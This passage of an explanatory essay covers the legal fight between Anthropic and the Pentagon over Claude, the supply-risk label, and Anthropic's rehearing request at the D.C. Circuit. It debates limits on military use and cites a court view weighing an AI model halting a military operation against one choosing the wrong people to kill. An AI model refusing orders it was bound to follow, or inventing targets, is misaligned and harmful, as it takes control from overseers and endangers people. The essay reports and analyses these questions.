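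Anthropic's best argument is that it refused before the battle, not during it. It published its two limits, explained them, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that makes climbing rope can refuse to sell it for lifting cargo if the rope might snap, without taking command of the ship. Anthropic knew from its own tests how Claude fails, and a model that invents a target could kill people whom no lawful order covered. Its lawyer said at the oral argument that the government could just not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies on its classified systems, so it had alternatives.

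That argument is convincing against the ban on doing business with Anthropic, but weaker against the decision to stop using Claude. A buyer who fears a product will fail may reject it even if the seller is honest. The comparison with rope also assumes that the seller's warning is only about safety, but Amodei said that some uses of AI undermine democratic values. If Anthropic objected only to Claude's reliability, its ban on autonomous weapons should end once the model passes adequate tests. An ethical objection would remain after those tests, and the company would be refusing to help with a lawful killing.

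According to RedState, the D.C. Circuit majority left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the danger of an AI model stopping a military operation against the danger of one picking the wrong people to kill. On this view, the government, not the manufacturer, decides how much power a military machine should have to refuse orders, at least when the government is the customer.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in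 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.
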